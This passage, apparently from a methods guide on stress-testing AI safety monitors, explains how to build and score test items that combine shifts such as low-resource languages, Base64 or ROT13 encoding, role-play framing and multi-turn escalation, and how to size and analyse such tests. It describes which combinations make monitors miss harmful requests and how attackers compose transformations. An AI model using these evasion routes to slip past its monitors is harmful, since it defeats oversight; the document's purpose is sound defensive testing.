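Another check translates the text back into English and measures how close it is to the original. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on all three of their similarity measures. This reduced their test from more than 300 single-turn requests to 47, and from 537 conversations to 55. If scores follow a normal distribution, only 16% of prompts can pass this cutoff on one measure, however good the translations are. The prompts that pass may also be the simplest. A fixed minimum score would avoid discarding good items just because others scored higher.

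Average scores can't rule out serious errors in a few items. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that average translation quality varied little between languages and concluded that translation quality was an implausible explanation for the safety differences it measured. That conclusion is reasonable for large differences in averages. But in the MultiJail audit, severe mistranslations turned up among the most extreme cases even though translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much a prompt's difficulty changed between languages.

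### Checking harmfulness

Some seeds aren't harmful to begin with. A language model rated MultiJail's 315 English prompts and judged 45 of them benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. If those ratings are right, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 14% of the harmful set.

A request can also become less harmful in an accurate translation. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) translated two English safety datasets into five Indian languages and found that some harms survived almost intact while others became distorted or disappeared. In the MultiJail audit, native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts whose difficulty had changed sharply. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, and five of these came across differently, for example as less threatening.

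One remedy is to localise the request by replacing foreign details with local ones, but this creates a different kind of test item. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), localised HarmBench prompts had lower attack success rates than direct translations on five of seven leading models, while some other models showed the opposite pattern. A tester should therefore treat translated and localised text as separate levels.

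To check an item, a person or a language model reads the decoded text and compares it with the monitor's policy, without seeing the seed's label. Bugnot and colleagues' safety judge agreed with human labels on 94.35% of a public set of 10,798 items. That agreement may be lower on encoded or translated text, so the judge should see the text after decoding.

A model can cause some harms only if it is capable enough. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that one part of HarmBench, apparently its copyright requests, measured capability instead of safety. A model that can't recall a copyrighted book will look safe when a user requests its text. Such requests are poor seeds for measuring end-to-end failure across languages.

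### Checking whether the target model understands

The most direct check is to ask the target model, in a separate conversation, to restate the request in plain English without answering it. Nawal and colleagues did this with their translated requests. Their four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0 to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The larger models recovered 60.1 to 94.7% in the same four languages.

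Combining shifts can make the problem much worse. The models Broomfield and colleagues tested understood about 45% of Welsh and Tamil instructions written as text, but only 2.83% when the same kinds of instructions appeared in images. The image attacks also succeeded less often in Welsh and Tamil than in English (8.58% compared with 22.35%). Someone looking only at attack success might conclude that switching to Welsh or Tamil had made the models safer.

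Broomfield and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge from a model's reply whether the model had understood the request. A short refusal may not show this. Asking the model to restate the request gives clearer evidence, although the model may refuse that too.

The tester can also separate real refusals from other non-harmful answers. When Nawal and colleagues required their small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated audit classed only 17.9% of the non-harmful answers as real refusals. In another 79.2%, the model blamed a language difficulty or produced nothing usable. No human checked the audit's classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain. The problem is much smaller for some models. In the MultiJail study, only 2.2% of responses from xAI's Grok models showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point.

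An item that the model can't decode should still count towards the monitor's miss rate, because the text contains a harmful request that another model, or the next version of this one, may be able to read. But a miss on such an item isn't an end-to-end failure, since the request does no harm if the model can't answer it.

Suppose a cell has 200 harmful items, and the target model understands 80 of them. The monitor misses 40 of those 80, and the model answers 24 of the 40 usefully. The monitor also misses 80 of the 120 items that the model doesn't understand. The results are then:

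- **Miss rate:** 120 of 200, or 60%.
- **End-to-end failure rate:** 24 of 200, or 12%.

Removing the items that the model couldn't read would lower the miss rate to 50% and hide part of the monitor's weakness. Counting every miss as an end-to-end failure would raise the end-to-end failure rate from 12% to 60%. If a later model understood every item and answered the missed requests at the same rate as before, end-to-end failure would rise to 36% even though the monitor hadn't changed.

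The model's actual answer takes priority over the comprehension check. The small models in Nawal and colleagues' study sometimes gave harmful answers to requests they had failed to restate, perhaps because they could draw on the English web page. Any useful harmful answer that gets past the monitor is an end-to-end failure, even if the model failed the check.

If the target model never produces a harmful answer to an item, a monitor that reads only responses has nothing to detect, so the tester should exclude that item from the monitor's miss rate. An activation probe depends on how the target model processes the text, so its miss rate on such items may change when the model improves. An item that can't be decoded even by reversing the transformations is broken, and the tester should repair or remove it.

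### Giving every harmful item a benign twin

Every harmful item in a combined cell needs a benign counterpart with the same language, encoding, length and number of turns. Otherwise a monitor that flags everything unusual will look perfect. For example, Broomfield and colleagues tested two guardrails for GPT-4o on disguised requests in images. One was NeMo Guardrails, and the other rewrites each input as plain English and checks whether the model refuses the rewritten version.

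| System | Attack success | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The two guardrails perform almost equally on the harmful items. Only the disguised benign items show that NeMo achieves its result by blocking far more harmless requests.

To make a twin, the tester writes a harmless request on the same subject as the harmful one and applies the same encoding, translation and padding. Some twins should contain alarming words, so that a monitor can't pass the test just by detecting those words. For their text attacks, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 1,200 harmless instructions with toxic words and 1,200 without, and disguised both sets by nearly the same process as the harmful ones. The tester should also compare the lengths of the finished items, because translation and encoding can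 change each item's length by a different amount.

Jailbreaks also need harmless twins, and *How I Aligned Your Model* tests harmless prompts placed inside jailbreaks. But some operators want their monitor to flag any jailbreak attempt, even around a harmless request. The tester has to check the monitor's policy before labelling these items, because the policy determines whether a flag is a false alarm or a correct detection.

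Twins also help explain a change on the harmful items. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The rate for benign requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so in Igbo the models were worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than simply more willing to fetch pages in general.

### Judges that grade some languages badly

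Testers don't need to grade the model's answers to measure the miss rate of a monitor that reads prompts, because each item takes its label from its seed. They do need to grade answers when measuring end-to-end failure or testing response monitors, and they usually use a language model for this.

Such judges tend to be less reliable outside English. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers on a five-point scale and compared its scores with those of one native speaker per language. The two gave the same score to 85% of 400 answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The team had no native speakers for the other four languages, so they translated a sample of answers into English and had GPT-4o grade them again. For answers to Igbo requests, the harmful-or-safe label stayed the same only 72.4% of the time, and the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. Either the judge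 missed harm in the original answers or the translation changed them, and the comparison can't show which.

A judge's errors can look like an interaction between shifts. Suppose 40% of answers are truly harmful in both English and Swahili, and the judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless answers as harmful in both languages. If it recognises 90% of harmful answers in English but only 70% in Swahili, the measured rates will be 39% and 31%. Swahili appears to make the system safer only because the judge reads it less well. With good estimates of the judge's two error rates, the tester can correct for this:

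true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

For Swahili, this gives (31% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 40%. The judge's error rates have to be measured on answers from the same cell, or at least the same language. The correction becomes unstable when the judge's recall is low.

Few researchers check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Most relied on a single judge, and the survey lists only one that combined the verdicts of several. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and its prompting strategy separately for each language.

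Agreement between several models helps, but the models may share the same weakness. High agreement with people can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The MultiJail study reports that its judge matched human evaluators on 93.2 to 96.6% of responses, but native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses. For the other non-English languages, the evaluators used Google Translate.

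### What people should check by hand

Researchers usually check a small random sample of translations. *Who Pays More for Safety?* had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language, while *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) had a reviewer proofread 100 and reports about 97% agreement. If a reviewer finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6% with 50 items or about 3% with 100. The sample should include items from every cell, since checking plain Swahili can't show whether encoding corrupted the text.

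The tester should also have people read the items with the most surprising results. Among the 50 MultiJail prompts whose difficulty changed most between languages, six had severe mistranslations, about three times as many as expected by chance. But checking only the monitor's misses would bias the results, because removing faulty items from the misses alone can only lower the miss rate. The reviewer should therefore see a mixture of flagged and missed items without knowing which are which, and apply the same standard to all.

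For some languages, the tester may not find anyone to check the translated items. Nawal and colleagues couldn't find suitable native speakers to check theirs. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a 24% rate of unsafe answers in Yoruba for one type of request, but this comes from six answers that a machine labelled and no Yoruba speaker verified. It may be better to choose another language that the tester can check properly than to fill a cell with unchecked items.

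### One seed in a two-by-two grid

The table uses the harmless seed "write an academic paper" to show how the checks work together. It crosses English and Swahili with plain text and Base64, and includes two faulty versions that a tester might produce. The comprehension results are invented.

| Cell and version | Finished item | Shifts present | Meaning kept | Still harmless | Model understands |
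|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain | write an academic paper | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Swahili, plain, first try | andika karatasi ya kitaaluma | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Swahili, plain, corrected | andika makala ya kitaaluma | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| English, Base64 | d3JpdGUgYW4gYWNhZGVtaWMgcGFwZXI= | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Swahili, Base64, encoded first | d3JpdGUgYW4gYWNhZGVtaWMgcGFwZXI= | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
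| Swahili, Base64, translated first | YW5kaWthIG1ha2FsYSB5YSBraXRhYWx1bWE= | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

In the first Swahili version, the translator used "karatasi", the everyday word for a sheet of paper. If a Swahili speaker replaces it with "makala", which means an article, the tester has to encode the corrected Swahili, because any Base64 item made from the first version contains the same mistake. An automatic check might have missed the problem, because translating the first version back into English could easily have produced "paper" again.

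If the tester encodes the request in Base64 before translating it, the translator doesn't recognise the string and leaves it unchanged. The item is then identical to the one in the English Base64 cell. A consistent monitor will give both items the same verdict, and the tester could wrongly conclude that language makes no difference once a request is encoded.

The last item passes every check except comprehension, so it stays in the grid. Its seed is harmless, so it is a false alarm if the monitor flags it. The matching harmful item goes through the same steps, and failing to flag it is a miss even if the model can't decode it.

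## Deciding how many combinations and items to run

Even with valid test items, a tester can rarely afford to run every combination of shifts. Take a test with five factors:

| Factor | Baseline (level 0) | Other levels (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili |
| Encoding | Plain text | Symbols for letters, ROT13, Base64 |
| Framing | Direct request | Story, role-play, programming task |
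| Length | Short | Medium, long |
| Turns | One message | Split over several messages, gradual escalation |

The full grid has 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 cells. A single-shift test runs 15 of them, the baseline and the 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 14 cells that differ from it in one factor. It misses the 77 cells that combine two shifts, such as Swahili with Base64, and the 628 that combine three or more.

The tester can choose cells in several ways, and each suits a different question:

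| Design | Cells in the example | What it can estimate | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shift test | 15 | Each shift's effect alone | Any interaction |
| Covering array | 20 | Whether any of the 20 cells is bad | Which shifts are responsible |
| Every pair on its own | 92 | All 77 two-way interactions | Anything about three or more shifts |
| Full factorial | 720 | Every interaction | Nothing in the grid, given enough items |
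| Random sample | Any number | The average miss rate over the grid | The worst cell |
| Adaptive search | Any number | How easily a given search finds failures | The average miss rate |

### Full and fractional grids

A full factorial, which runs every cell, needs only a few items per cell if the tester only wants averages. With five harmful items per cell, the grid needs 3,600 in total. Each language then has 720, and each pairing of a language with an encoding has 180, spread over all the framings, lengths and turns. The tester can estimate those averages well, but five items are far too few to estimate the result for any one cell. Averages can also hide compounding, as they did in the multimodal experiments of Kang and colleagues.

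A fractional factorial saves cells by running only a chosen part of the grid. This requires assuming that some interactions are zero, and if they aren't, they distort the other estimates. Suppose the miss rate is 0.6% with none of three shifts (A, B and C), 6.7% with any one, 30.9% with any two and 69.1% with all three. The tester runs only the baseline and the three pairs. To estimate the effect of A, the tester subtracts the average of the two cells without A (the baseline and BC) from the average of the two with it (AB and AC), which gives 15 percentage points. The other half of the grid, with the three single shifts and the triple, gives 31 points, and the full grid gives 23.

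Both halves give the wrong estimate of A's effect because each mixes it with the interaction between B and C, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Aliasing does little harm when interactions are small, but the purpose of a combined-shift test is to find out whether they are small.

To estimate every two-way interaction in the 720-cell example, the tester needs at least 92 cells: one for the baseline, 14 for the single shifts and 77 for the pairs. The simplest choice is to run each pair with everything else at baseline. No fraction of the 720 cells can be perfectly balanced, because the factors have different numbers of levels. For every pair of levels to occur equally often, the number of cells must be divisible by 20, 16, 15, 12 and 9, and the smallest such number is 720. If all five factors had four levels, 16 cells would be enough for that balance.

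### What a covering array finds

A covering array is a small set of cells in which every pair of levels from different factors occurs at least once. The example needs at least 5 × 4 = 20 cells, because each language has to meet each encoding. Twenty are also enough. In this array, the three digits give the levels of framing, length and turns, in that order:

| | Plain text | Symbols | ROT13 | Base64 |
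|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 000 | 120 | 201 | 312 |
| Spanish | 111 | 002 | 320 | 200 |
| Hindi | 222 | 301 | 010 | 100 |
| Bengali | 300 | 210 | 102 | 021 |
| Swahili | 000 | 111 | 222 | 300 |

For example, the Bengali Base64 cell contains "021", which means a direct request in a long text, split over several messages. Testers can generate such arrays with software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs, including ACTS and PICT.

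The array is so small because each cell tests ten pairs of levels at once, which also makes its results hard to interpret. Seventeen of the 20 cells combine three or more shifts, and only one, Bengali in a programming task, combines exactly two. If the monitor misses most items in the Bengali Base64 cell, the cause could be any of its four shifts, six pairs or four triples, or all four together. Single-shift cells can rule out the individual shifts, but none of the six pairs occurs in any other cell, so the array can't distinguish between them.

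Software testers have the same difficulty. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) notes that a covering array can reveal that a faulty interaction exists, but testers generally can't tell from the results which one it is. Locating arrays add tests so that each possible faulty interaction produces a different pattern of failures, and the number added can be small. In an example from *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023), a covering array for four two-level factors has six tests, and a locating array that can identify one faulty pair has seven. But locating arrays assume a limited number of faults and tests that clearly pass or fail. A monitor's miss rate may instead rise slightly in many combinations, without a clear pattern that identifies the interaction responsible.

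A low miss rate in a covering array is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a third shift can hide the effect of a pair. For instance, the third shift might make the text so odd that the monitor flags everything. The tester has then covered the pair without learning how the monitor handles it alone.

### Do failures need only a few factors?

The case for covering arrays rests on evidence about ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each known failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two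 conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n settings is as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In the 720-cell example, covering all combinations of three factors takes at least 80 cells, and all combinations of four takes at least 240, a third of the grid.

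Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to inputs with a few discrete values and software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A monitor meets neither condition, because "Swahili" and "story" each cover an endless variety of texts, and a conversation is a sequence of events.

The argument is weaker still when there is an attacker, though some evidence suggests that security flaws are simple too. NIST reviewed more than 3,000 reports of buffer overflows, a common kind of security hole, and found that a single parameter seemed to cause over 90% of them and that two or three caused the rest. Attackers may also not need complicated combinations, since many guard models fail under one shift. But NIST's counts include only flaws that people have found, and flaws that need five conditions are probably underrepresented because they are harder to find. And once a developer has fixed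 every failure that one or two shifts can cause, an attacker has to combine three or more.

A monitor can also fail because the effects of several shifts add up, even if no particular combination is at fault. Suppose its average score on harmful requests is 5 standard deviations above the threshold and each shift lowers it by 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the monitor misses 0.02% of requests under one shift, 2.3% under two, 31% under three and 84% under four. A tester who tested each of the 77 pairs separately would conclude that the monitor was fairly safe. The 20-cell covering array would reveal the problem, because most of its cells happen to contain three or four shifts.

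An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which combination will work. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, found that a single random combination of text transformations rarely succeeded against a language model, but that with 25 tries per request, at least one usually did. Pair coverage is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that other combinations will fail.

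### Coverage in machine learning

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to training data. They described images of handwritten digits by four features, including the digit itself and how dense the ink was, and listed every pair of feature values that occurred in the training set. They then rotated the images. At 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when they contained only pairs from the training set, and 18% when they contained at least one new pair.

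A tester who can see a monitor's training data could use the same method to choose cells. If the data include Swahili and Base64 but never both together, that pair is worth testing early. The method depends heavily on which features the tester counts. Cody and colleagues found no relation between coverage and error when they left out one of their four features, the only one that changed much with rotation. They also point out that a model's failures can be random, so trying each combination once may not be enough. Testers of ordinary software normally run one test per row of a covering array, but a monitor needs enough items in every row to estimate a rate.

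Some coverage measures for tests of language models' safety are instead based on the model's hidden states. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and extracted 64 main directions in which its hidden states varied. They treat each direction as a safety concept. One of their six criteria, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 pairs of concepts that at least one test prompt activates together.

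Padding a test suite barely raises these measures. When the team added harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones, older measures based on individual neurons rose by an average of 22% on one benchmark, while the new ones rose by less than 1%. But a high score doesn't mean that a suite contains many combinations of shifts. On the model Qwen 2.5, plain harmful requests alone gave a pairwise coverage of 1.00, the maximum. A tester who wants to know whether a suite includes a particular combination, such as Swahili in Base64, still has to count the cells.

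### Random sampling and adaptive search

Twenty cells drawn at random from the 720 would cover about 58 of the 77 pairs on average, so a covering array of the same size is better for covering every pair. Random sampling, however, supports conclusions about the cells nobody ran. If a tester draws 60 cells at random and finds none with a serious problem, at most about 5% of all cells are likely to have one. A covering array does not support this inference because its cells are not chosen at random.

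The most efficient way to estimate the average miss rate is to draw a new random cell for every item. With 300 independent harmful items and an average miss rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. But this average gives all 720 cells equal weight, while real users send far more plain English than Bengali in ROT13, and attackers send whatever works. The average therefore doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary traffic or an attacker's chance of success.

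If the aim is to find failures, neither random sampling nor pair coverage does especially well. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, ran a full grid on models that answer questions about images. Each of its 400 combinations pairs an altered image with an altered question. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Among these, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL and 26% for Qwen3-VL failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. Because they had the full grid, Wan and Wang could work out how many of the vulnerable questions a shorter test would have caught. With 25 combinations per question, the results were:

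| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Those that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice, but an array's success also depended on luck. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 64 arrays found between 41% and 61% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes worked better than the best array.

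Testing the strongest changes first may work less well for safety monitors, because a heavy disguise can be easier to flag than a light one. It also misses failures, since 14% and 11% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes still failed elsewhere in the grid. The method in the last row of the table is more promising. A tester who already has results for other monitors could start with the cells where those monitors did worst.

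An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) described each test prompt by features such as topic, politeness, slang and typos. An evolutionary algorithm kept the feature combinations that drew the least safe answers, then mixed and mutated them. On six language models, the failure rate of its tests averaged 2.2 times that of the best alternative. An alternative that covered all combinations of four features did about as well as random sampling.

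The search found more failures than random sampling, but not always more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped all failures into clusters. On Mistral 7B, where failures were common, random sampling reached 92% of the clusters and the search reached 82%. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarer, the search reached 98% and random sampling reached 96%. All these figures measure unsafe answers from the target models, so they don't show how well the search would work against a monitor.

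A search that rewards misses by a monitor will also favour items that have lost their harmful meaning, because the monitor correctly lets those through and the search counts them as misses. Someone therefore has to check the items the search selects at least as carefully as those in the fixed grid.

A search that finds nothing shows only that the search method failed within the budget used, so the tester should report the number of tries, as with attacks spread over a conversation. Arif and colleagues' method predicts results for combinations of three or four changes from results for single changes and pairs. They found that running all the single changes and pairs first was more informative than running the same number of random tests, but they say the method doesn't apply to attacks that optimise the input against the model.

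### How many items each cell needs

A cell with no observed misses can still have a substantial miss rate. Doctors use a simple rule for the same problem. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications. By the same rule, zero misses in 30 items is consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 items without a miss.

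This table shows what different cell sizes can establish. The last column uses the threshold model's miss rates of 0.6% at baseline, 6.7% under each of two shifts and 30.9% under both:

| Harmful items per cell | Upper limit after zero misses | 95% interval if 30% are missed | Size of the interaction in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 17% to 48% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22% to 40% | 3.1 |
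| 200 | 1.5% | 24% to 37% | 4.4 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25% to 35% | 5.3 |

The intervals in the third column are Wilson intervals. The more familiar formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in small cells. With zero misses, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items. The familiar intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals were about right. Addagada's Wilson intervals show that cells of about 30 items give only rough estimates. The most striking result in that study, a 33% success rate for Arabic answers, has an interval of 19% to 51%.

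Interactions are harder to measure than miss rates because they combine the errors of four cells. On the adding scale,

interaction = m_AB − m_A − m_B + m₀,

and if the cells are independent and each has n items, its standard error is

√[(m_AB(1 − m_AB) + m_A(1 − m_A) + m_B(1 − m_B) + m₀(1 − m₀)) ÷ n].

The four miss rates above give an interaction of 18 points. With 30 items per cell, the standard error is 10.7 points, so the interaction is only 1.7 standard errors from zero and a test at the usual 5% level would fail to detect it more often than not. With 100 items per cell, the standard error is 5.9 points, and the same test would detect the interaction almost nine times out of ten. An interaction half as large would need about four times as many items to be detected as often.

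These calculations use the true miss rates, which the tester doesn't know. If the baseline cell shows no misses, the formula treats its miss rate as known exactly. A Bayesian simulation avoids this. For each cell, the tester draws a plausible miss rate from a beta distribution with parameters (1 + misses) and (1 + catches), then calculates the interaction from the four draws. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a 95% interval.

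The number of benign items needs its own calculation because acceptable false-alarm rates are so low. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1%, and to confirm a rate that low in one cell, a tester would need about 3,000 benign items with none flagged. With 200 benign items, the tester can detect a monitor that flags all Morse code, but not a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### What linked items change

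The standard error above assumes that each cell has its own requests. If the tester turns every seed into an item for every cell, as the previous section recommends, the cells' results are correlated. A seed that is hard to detect in Swahili is probably also hard to detect in Base64-encoded Swahili.

Linking items across cells usually makes comparisons more precise, because the difficulty of the seed partly cancels out. The tester can calculate the interaction separately for each seed, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and then average over the seeds. If each shift in the threshold model lowers every seed's score by the same amount, linking reduces the standard error of the interaction from 5.9 to 5.2 points with 100 seeds. The interaction is then 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 3.1. The gain is modest, and linking can sometimes increase the error, because an interaction adds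 some cells and subtracts others. The better reason to link items is that it rules out different requests as the cause of a difference between cells.

Linking also means that a test may contain much less information than its number of items suggests. A test with 33 cells and 100 seeds has 3,300 harmful items but only 100 independent requests. To get intervals that account for this, the tester can resample whole seeds, keeping all versions of each seed together, and recalculate every result each time. Wan and Wang did this with images, resampling 1,065 groups of questions 2,000 times. The questions in each group shared one image, and each group kept all its questions, conditions and models.

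Items within a cell can also be correlated. Suppose a tester gets 300 items by writing ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and results for paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 items give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones. Zero misses would support an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate, not the 1% that 300 independent items would support. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for clustered questions gave unreliable confidence intervals in small tests, so writing more requests is better than writing more paraphrases.

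### Many cells, many comparisons

A tester who checks all 77 pairs for an interaction at the 5% level should expect about four false positives even if no interactions exist. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 77 comparisons, an estimated interaction has to be about 3.4 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to count as significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point interaction, the tester then needs about 190 harmful items per cell, compared with about 82 for a single planned comparison. Choosing a few important pairs in advance therefore reduces the number of items needed.

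The worst cell in a large test also tends to look worse than it is. If 20 cells all have a true miss rate of 20% and each is tested on 30 independent items, the highest measured rate will typically be about 34% by chance. If the tester reports that cell as the monitor's weak point, the finding will mostly disappear when someone repeats the test. Retesting the cell on new items solves this problem too, because the luck that made it look bad doesn't carry over.

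### A two-stage plan

One design can't both search widely and measure interactions precisely at a reasonable cost, so it makes sense to split the test in two. In the 720-cell example, the first stage could work like this:

1. Run the 15 single-shift cells and the 20 cells of the covering array. The baseline and plain Swahili belong to both, which leaves 33 cells.
2. Write 30 harmful seeds with benign twins, and turn each pair into items for every cell. This makes 33 × 60 = 1,980 items.
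3. Pick about three cells for closer study. Start with the highest miss rates, but skip any cell where one of the shifts alone does nearly as much damage.
4. Look at the benign items as well, and pick a cell with many false alarms if it would matter in deployment.

Thirty items per cell are enough to detect a high miss rate, though too few to estimate it precisely. If the true miss rate is 30%, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 items is about 1 in 44,000. If almost every cell in the array has a very high miss rate, the combinations are too heavy to show where the monitor starts to fail, and the tester should repeat the stage with milder levels.

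The second stage uses new seeds to find out which shifts cause a chosen cell's high miss rate. A cell with four shifts contains six pairs, and each pair needs a full two-by-two grid. The grids share cells, so together they need only the baseline, the four single-shift cells and the six two-shift cells. The tester should also rerun the original cell to see whether its miss rate is still high.

Testing three such cells takes at most 34 cells in total, because they share the baseline, and gives up to 18 interactions to test. With a Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons, about 150 harmful items per cell give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction like the 18-point one. With a benign twin for each harmful item, that makes 34 × 300 = 10,200 items. The whole plan takes 12,180 items made from 180 pairs of seeds, compared with 288,000 items for the full grid at 200 harmful and 200 benign items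 per cell.

Sometimes the original cell still has a high miss rate but none of its pairs does. The high rate then occurs only when three or four shifts are combined, and the tester can run the cell's four triples next. The tester can also use the pair results already measured, with the formula for predicting three shifts from pairs, to get a reference prediction for each triple.

An adaptive search works best after both stages, starting from the worst cells. It will probably find higher miss rates than the grid did, and the tester should rerun the combinations it finds on fresh seeds before reporting their miss rates.

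## Reading, reporting and retesting

To turn thousands of scores or verdicts into miss rates and false-alarm rates, the tester has to choose a threshold, decide how to treat unreadable outputs, and choose how to summarise the cells. Any of these choices can hide a weakness, so the tester should make them before looking at the combined cells.

### Fixing the threshold

If the monitor is already deployed, the tester should use its deployed threshold. Otherwise the tester picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, finds the threshold that gives this rate on benign baseline data, and applies the same threshold to every cell. Some prompted language models return only a verdict and have no threshold, so the tester keeps the model version, instructions and token limit constant instead.

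Thresholds set separately for each cell to equalize false-alarm rates can't be used in deployment, where the shifts in a given request are unknown. The report should include miss rates at these thresholds only as a separate diagnosis, to show whether the monitor still ranks harmful requests above benign ones.

Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of benign data. A 0.1% false-alarm rate is one false alarm in 1,000 benign prompts, or ten in 10,000. Even with 10,000 prompts, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

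The tester also needs to measure false alarms on benign items that were not used to set the thresholds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* used the same 500 prompts for its control runs and for setting its thresholds, and warns that its false-alarm rates are therefore not an independent estimate.

A monitor's false-alarm rate at baseline is weak evidence of its rate in other benign cells. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Each cell therefore needs its own false-alarm rate, measured on the benign twins.

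### Outputs that contain no verdict

Sometimes a monitor returns no usable score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number. With a limit of 16 tokens per reply, all three models used every token on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply to every prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 to 100% of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

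The effect of an empty reply depends on the program that reads it. The study's program gave empty replies the highest risk score, so several models at first seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. A program that gave empty replies the lowest score would have let every attack through without an error message.

The token limit can matter more for harmful items than for benign ones. To give a valid score half the time, o3 needed about 46 tokens on simple benign prompts and about 117 on harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. At 80 tokens it scored only 13% of those harmful prompts, although the fitted curve implies it would score nearly all the benign ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of harmfulness, length and suffix, but any of them could be present in a combined cell. A tester who checks the token limit only on plain English prompts could easily miss the problem.

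Suppose a cell has 200 harmful and 200 benign items. The monitor flags 120 of the harmful items, passes 20 and returns nothing for 60. It flags four benign items, passes 186 and returns nothing for ten. The error rates depend on how the tester counts the empty replies:

| Treatment of empty replies | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| Count the request as allowed | 40% | 2% |
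| Count the request as blocked | 10% | 7% |

The tester should treat empty replies the way the deployed system does, and report their number in a separate column. If nobody knows what the system does, the cautious choice is to report the 40% miss rate and the 7% false-alarm rate together. In deployment, an empty or cut-off reply should never count as "safe". The system can retry with a higher limit, then block the request or send it to another monitor.

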